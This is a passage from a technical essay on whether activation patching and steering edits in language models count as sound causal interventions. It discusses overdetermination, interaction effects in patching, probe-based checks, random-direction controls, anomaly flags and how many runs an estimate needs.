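with both equal to 1 on some prompt. Ablating A₁ leaves Y at 1. Path patching gives the same answer, because A₂ was never responding to A₁ and holding it at 1 makes no difference. Y changes only if we also set A₂ to 0. A₁ is still a direct cause of Y on Woodward's definition, which lets us hold A₂ at a value other than its usual one. The single ablation was a sound intervention, but it tested A₁ against only one background.

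Backup heads are an example of what philosophers call preemption, rather than overdetermination. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a target, and Suzy's breaks it before Billy's can. According to Mueller, preemption is easier to investigate because researchers can ablate the components they have found and see which others become important. With overdetermination, they don't know where to start, and testing every combination of components is impossible in a large network.

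As a partial remedy, Mueller suggests activating components as well as ablating them. On a prompt where A₁ and A₂ are both 0, setting A₁ to 1 raises Y to 1, which reveals the effect that ablation missed. Wang and colleagues test for missing parts by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the results. If the circuit contains only one of two redundant parts, removing that part disables the circuit but not the model. Removing randomly chosen heads revealed little, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit's and the model's logit differences up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit was therefore incomplete, although it reproduced most of the model's performance.

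Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components with similar functions usually add up, so removing one still makes some difference.

The choice of outcome can also hide a cause. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Researchers who keep only components that affect the final output may likewise discard the ones that explain an intermediate step. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M contained a feature with no apparent cause. When Mueller used that feature's activation as the outcome instead of the next-token logits, he found upstream features that detect single numbers, number sequences and increasing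 sequences.

### Interaction effects in patching

Overdetermination is an extreme form of interaction, which occurs when one component's effect depends on the state of others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how interaction affects patching scores. They compare a "clean" prompt, which calls for the behaviour, with an altered, "corrupted" one. Copying a component's clean activation into the corrupted run measures what they call its pure indirect effect. The usual method copies the corrupted activation into the clean run, which measures the pure indirect effect plus an interaction.

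Suppose A₁ and A₂ are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Copying the clean A₁ into the corrupted run raises Y from 0 to 1, so the pure effect is 1. Copying the corrupted A₁ into the clean run changes nothing, so the usual score is 0. The interaction is the usual score minus the pure effect, or −1.

The GPT-2 name mover head whose two scores were 2.575 and 0.294 has an interaction of −2.281. It ranks first among the model's 144 heads by pure effect but only twelfth by the usual score. However, ranking by pure effect misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name, because restoring one of them does little while the heads that depend on it are still processing a sentence with no repeated name.

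Both patches satisfy the four clauses, but neither measures the head's importance in every state of the network.

Interactions between groups of heads can be just as large. Patching the 26 heads of the indirect object identification circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and patching the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Patching all 144 together lowered it by 3.68, less than patching the circuit alone. The other heads therefore raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but lower it, towards the wrong name, when the circuit is patched.

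Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction disappears when the later layers respond linearly to the changes, and that it is small when the clean and corrupted prompts produce similar activations. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the prompts differ by one word, the two ways of patching ranked the heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 medium, where the corrupted prompts had no repeated name, the correlation was 0.15.

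Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from known programs. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component. A method can therefore do well on most of these models without having to handle interactions.

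## How to check an edit against the four clauses

A researcher who overwrites a whole activation vector can check the edit by comparing the stored activations before and after. For a feature, every check depends on some way of measuring the feature, usually a probe. In the two-feature example the measurement is exact, because f_u and f_t recover u and t from r without error. The first edit below should raise u by 1, and the other three should set it to 0:

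| Edit | u afterwards | t afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Add e_u | u + 1 | t |
| Remove the component along e_u | −0.6t | t |
| Remove the component along f_u | 0 | t + 0.6u |
| Read along f_u, write along e_u | 0 | t |

A failure of I1 or I2 appears in the middle column, and a failure of I3 appears in the last column. I4 depends on how the researcher assigns edits to prompts, so it needs a separate check.

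### Reading the feature back

A researcher can test I1 by measuring the feature after the edit with a probe that was not used to make the edit. If the reading stays the same at every setting of the edit, I1 fails. If the reading changes to an unintended value, such as −0.6t instead of 0, the edit changes u, but not in the way the researcher described.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned this check into a score. They had BERT choose "locks" or "lock" to fill the gap in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ... the door". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and the other property was that of the nearer noun, "keys". They trained one set of probes to make the edits and another set, on different sentences, to check them. The two properties varied independently in the checking probes' sentences,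 so a probe for one could not rely on the other.

Completeness, the score for the target property, is 1 minus the distance between the checking probe's probabilities and the intended ones. If the edit should make the subject plural and the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. Selectivity is 1 minus the distance the other property moved, divided by the furthest it could have moved. If the probability that the nearer noun is plural falls from 0.7 to 0.5, it has moved 0.2 out of a possible 0.7, so selectivity is about 0.71. The harmonic mean of the two scores, here 0.80, is low whenever either score is low, so an edit that does nothing can't get a high overall score from its perfect selectivity.

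Canby and colleagues found a trade-off between the two scores, and no method did well on both in every layer. Edits that gave a property a new value were more reliable than edits that erased it. Linear edits worked better in later layers and non-linear ones in early and middle layers.

Reading a value accurately from the activations does not show that the model uses it. A property erased at one layer is also worth measuring again at later layers, because *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes cases where probes could recover an erased property there.

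In experiments on sequences of moves, Shih and colleagues tested directly whether the model used the state they had edited in. They copied the activation for an altered state from another text, where the next move led to a different result. If the activation had simply carried over an answer, the model would have given the other text's result. Instead, in 80% of cases under one set of rules, it applied the current move to the altered state. This test requires a known rule for what should happen next, which researchers don't have for a feature like honesty.

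### Checking whether the prompt still matters

To check I2, a researcher can apply the edit at one setting to many prompts and plot the new value of the feature against its old value and against other features. Any nonzero slope indicates a breach. Adding e_u gives a slope of 1 against the old value of u. Removing the component along e_u gives a slope of 0 against the old value but −0.6 against t, so plotting only against the old value would miss the breach.

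The test prompts need to vary in t. If t is 2 on every prompt, the faulty edit sets u to −1.2 every time and appears to hold it constant. It is also better to plot a probe's raw score than its probability, because the probability of "plural" may be 99% on every prompt while the raw score varies widely. An imperfect probe may respond to t even when u is constant, which will make the edit look worse than it is.

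### Measuring what else changed

A researcher can test I3 by reading other features, such as t, at the same layer and token as the edit, before any later layer runs. A change in t at that point cannot be an effect of u, because the model has computed nothing in between. In later layers, a change in another feature could be a side effect of the edit or a legitimate effect of u. If t changed, the researcher can repeat the edit while restoring t to its old value. If Y differs from its value after the first edit, the change in t contributed to the original result.

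Testing an edit on benchmarks finds only the side effects that those benchmarks measure. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose steering strengths for seven behaviours in four models, limiting how much accuracy could fall on three standard benchmarks, and then tested the chosen edits on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the edits still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did. Even the edits that passed could have damaged abilities that the three benchmarks did not cover.

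Repeating the edit with random directions of equal size tests whether any disturbance that large would have had the same effect. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets the size as a fraction of the residual stream's length, because that length grows with model size. To pass its test, a direction for Paris must raise the score of Paris-related words relative to Tokyo-related ones, a direction for Tokyo must do the reverse, and random directions must do neither.

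An edit can outperform random directions and still violate I3. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so the contaminated vector e_u + 0.5e_t would easily outperform random directions even though it changes length as well as politeness.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, tried harder comparisons for a vector that steers Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy. They did not simply match lengths, because outputs are more sensitive to some directions than to others. They adjusted each direction's strength until it shifted the model's predictions on neutral prompts by about the same amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the edit. The steering vector then changed the outcome, a difference between two logits, by 4.23. They compared it with 320 directions of each of three kinds:

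| Comparison directions | Typical cosine with the steering vector | 95th percentile of effects | Effects above 4.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ±0.01 | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random, within the eight main directions of variation | ±0.34 | 3.84 | 0 |
| Same contrast pairs, with random signs | ±0.58 | 4.12 | 4 |

For the last row, Luo and colleagues recomputed the difference of means after reversing each pair's difference with probability one half. The steering vector narrowly failed this comparison by their preset standard. But all four directions that beat it had cosines above 0.80 with it, so they were largely the same direction, and the failure is weak evidence that the vector's effect is unspecific. None of the three comparisons would reveal a contaminated contrast set, because the unwanted property would be part of the steering vector.

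### Comparing runs of the same prompt

To check I4, a researcher can list the value each edit writes alongside the properties of the prompt it edits, and look for correlations. If the value correlates with another cause of Y, comparisons among the edited runs are confounded, as they were for patches from opposite sources. Finding no correlation is reassuring only about the listed properties. Assigning the values at random also balances unlisted properties on average, and comparing each edited run with the unedited run on the same prompt makes the list unnecessary.

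Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, combine this comparison with a partial check on I3. They tested whether directions that distinguish true from false statements affect what a model predicts, or only shift all of its predictions. They used a difference-in-differences design, which economists use to compare the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group.

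In a statement such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia", they edited the activation at the last token before "Latvia". They moved it along the truth direction in one run and against it in another. In each run they recorded how far the log-probability of the correct ending had moved from its unedited value, and did the same for a random ending with the same number of tokens. With invented figures, the four results might be:

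| Ending | Edit along the direction | Edit against it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.8 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| Random | +0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

The specific effect is

$$\beta_3 = (\Delta^+_{\text{correct}} - \Delta^-_{\text{correct}}) - (\Delta^+_{\text{random}} - \Delta^-_{\text{random}}) = 1.2 - 0.6 = 0.6.$$

So half of the apparent effect on the correct ending was a general shift. I4 holds because all four results come from the same prompt. For one-token endings, β₃ is the difference between the logit differences in the two edited runs.

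Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad repeated this for all 48 combinations of 16 models and three sets of statements. They set the strength of each edit at one or three standard deviations of the probe's scores, so that edits were comparable across probes with different scales. To pool the results, they divided the absolute value of β₃ by the unexplained variation. At the higher strength, the direction from their own probe scored 0.439, one from an earlier method called TTPD scored 0.411, and a difference of means scored 0.155. Because these scores use absolute values, a direction that consistently lowered the correct ending would score as well as one that raised it.

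A large β₃ does not establish I3 either. If the random ending is not a country, a direction that promotes country names in general will raise "Latvia" more than it raises the random ending. Using another country as the comparison would rule out that explanation, but not all others.

### Flagging unusual activations

An edit can pass all these tests and still create a combination of activations that the model never produces. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) checks for this automatically in reward models, which score answers and help to train language models. It patches activations between a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt and warns when the result is unusual.

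It first records a component's activations on ordinary inputs and calculates their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the entries vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a patched activation a is

$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}.$$

Unlike ordinary distance, D accounts for correlations. Suppose two entries each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The point (1, 1) has D = 1.03, but (1, −1) has D = 4.47, even though each entry is only one standard deviation from its mean. Patching only one entry can easily produce such a point.

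The software flags activations with D above 2. It labels a flagged patch "harmless" if it changes the score by less than 10% of the original difference between the two answers, and "pernicious" otherwise. A run's reliability is 1 minus the share of components with pernicious patches, and the software warns the user if this falls below 0.7. In a model with 32 layers and two components per layer, 20 pernicious patches are enough to trigger the warning, since 1 − 20/64 is about 0.69.

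Activations in the two reward models that Nadaf studied have 4,096 entries. If activations of that size are normally distributed, a typical value of D is about √4096 = 64, so a threshold of 2 applied to the whole vector will flag almost every ordinary activation. A safer threshold would be a high percentile of the distances measured on ordinary activations not used to estimate μ and Σ.

The label "pernicious" is also too strong, because it applies to any unusual activation with a sizeable effect, whether or not the effect depends on a normally inactive pathway. A flag is a reason to look for such a pathway before drawing conclusions about how the model normally works.

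### How many runs are enough?

Researchers usually average over a sample of prompts and edits, so they also need to know how far chance could have moved the average. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives guarantees for scores between 0 and 1, provided that the researcher draws prompts and edits at random from stated distributions. If the number of runs n is fixed in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average is within ε of the true value when

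$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 95% confidence and a margin of 0.05, this requires 738 runs. The guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the average and stops when it looks good, because each check is another chance to be misled. A confidence sequence remains valid however often the researcher checks. One version allows an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²) at the nth run, which sums to δ over all n. Its margin is wider, at 0.070 instead of 0.030 after 2,000 runs.

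A second version narrows the margin by using an imaginary gambler who bets against each possible value m of the true average. Each run multiplies the gambler's capital by 1 + λ(score − m), where λ is a bet chosen from earlier results. If m is the true average, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, so any m for which it does can be ruled out. Ruling out wrong values takes few runs when the scores vary little.

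On the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small, a circuit's score was the share of normal behaviour recovered by restoring its heads. A 13-head circuit averaged 0.972. The betting method needed 102 runs to confirm that the true average was at least 0.90, while the simpler sequence needed 1,875.

The distribution of edits can matter more than the number of runs. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, one simplified model agreed with the original on 98.4% of tests when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 55.9% when the chance was 50%.

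Drawing edits independently of prompts ensures I4, but the calculation does not depend on whether I1 to I3 hold. A patch that copies five features will get a narrow, valid interval for the combined effect of all five. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* notes this limit and distinguishes estimating a causal quantity from identification, which concerns whether that quantity answers the causal question.

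### Do researchers state their assumptions?

For their May 2026 position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu audited how researchers handled identification in ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, including the circuit study by Wang and colleagues. For each paper, one coder recorded whether the researchers made a causal claim in the abstract, stated the assumptions behind it in the text, tested those assumptions, and treated a performance measure as sufficient proof of a causal claim.

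None of the ten papers had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. Three included a partial test of their assumptions. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without further argument, and three did so in part. The other two, the conference paper by Makelov and colleagues and the study by Canby and colleagues, kept the measure separate from the causal claim. Both are about how methods fail.

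Two people then coded 30 papers independently. They again recorded no dedicated section in any paper, and between 19 and 26 papers relied on a performance measure, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal a section in the main text, so the larger audit adds little to the finding about missing sections. The coders also agreed on the disclosure of assumptions in only 57% of cases. Lin and Liu do not present either sample as an estimate for the whole field.

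They list three assumptions behind activation patching:

- **Circuit completeness.** The patched components account for all the causal pathways.
- **Pathway exclusivity.** The patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits.
- **Metric sufficiency.** The measured outcome reflects the property of interest.

Woodward's clauses differ from Lin and Liu's three assumptions of completeness, pathway exclusivity and metric sufficiency. None of the clauses requires completeness, since a patch can be a sound intervention on one of several causes. Completeness matters for the further claim that a circuit is the whole mechanism. Pathway exclusivity overlaps with I3, but I3 allows a dormant pathway downstream of X. Metric sufficiency concerns the choice of Y. Lin and Liu's list doesn't cover whether the patch set the intended value or whether the source was chosen independently of the prompt, so a researcher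 could state all three assumptions and still overlook a violation of I4.

### Sufficient components and necessary ones

Even a sound intervention supports only some claims. Joshi and colleagues give the example of researchers who patch a component, see a behaviour change, and call the component "the mechanism". The patch shows that changing the component is sufficient to shift the output on average, but not that the behaviour needs the component or that no other component could produce it.

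These claims come apart in the overdetermination example, Y = max(A₁, A₂), and they come apart the other way if we replace the maximum with the minimum:

| Outcome | Restore A₁ alone (both start at 0) | Remove A₁ alone (both start at 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Y = max(A₁, A₂) | Y rises to 1 | Y stays at 1 |
| Y = min(A₁, A₂) | Y stays at 0 | Y falls to 0 |

In the first network, A₁ is sufficient but not necessary, because A₂ can do the same job. In the second, A₁ is necessary but not sufficient. Patching in both directions distinguishes the two cases, and Nadaf's software can patch in either direction. Copying activations from the rejected answer into the preferred one tests necessity, and the reverse tests sufficiency. Neither test shows that a component is the only one that can do its job, because that would require ruling out the alternatives.

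Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. They found that roughly half the claims could be read as saying more than the method supported. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings, because verbs such as "encodes" can describe either a correlation or a causal role.

### Is the standard too strict?

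No experiment is ideal. Drug trials lose patients, and laboratory instruments disturb what they measure. If causal claims about features required edits that met all four clauses perfectly, researchers could make almost none, and they might reasonably ignore the standard.

This objection fails because what a causal claim means is different from the evidence for it. On Woodward's account, "u raises Y by 2 per unit" describes what would happen under an ideal intervention on u. An actual edit can support that claim without being ideal, as long as its departure from the conditions is small or of known size. Suppose an edit raises u by 1 and Y by 2.15, and checks show that it changes t by at most 0.05. If t affects Y by no more than 4 per unit, the side effect accounts for at most 0.2 of the change in Y, so the effect of u lies between 1.95 and 2.35.

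A large breach can be just as manageable. The contaminated politeness vector raised Y by 3.5 while changing t by 0.5. If a separate experiment shows that t raises Y by 3 per unit, we can subtract 1.5 and recover the correct effect of 2. If we know only that t changes Y by at most 4 per unit in either direction, the effect of u must be between 1.5 and 5.5, so it is positive. Without any information about the change in t, a rise of 3.5 is compatible with any effect of u, including none. Lin and Liu make a similar point about economics, where requiring authors to state their assumptions gave critics something definite to test, though it did not end disputes.

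Some researchers don't need the standard. Joshi and colleagues describe a pragmatic school that judges interpretability by success on well-chosen practical tasks. Someone who only wants a model to refuse harmful requests more often can measure refusals without checking how the edit produces them. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one set of prompts is a guide to other prompts only if it rules out explanations under which the edit would fail on them. For example, a vector that works by making answers shorter may stop working on prompts that already call for short answers.

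A more sceptical essay, *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, argues that the problem arises before any experiment starts. Researchers propose an intervention, others later show that it did not measure what the first group thought, and the two sides argue over the correct edit. According to the essay, no formal method can determine what a variable such as "truthfulness" means, and people have to check examples by hand and publish how they labelled them.

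An edit can satisfy all four clauses for the quantity that a probe reads even if "truthfulness" is a poor label for that quantity. The rest of the check is still not arbitrary. Once a researcher has defined u by a reading direction, they can calculate whether an edit sets u to 0 or to −0.6t, and two researchers who disagree about what to call u will get the same answer.
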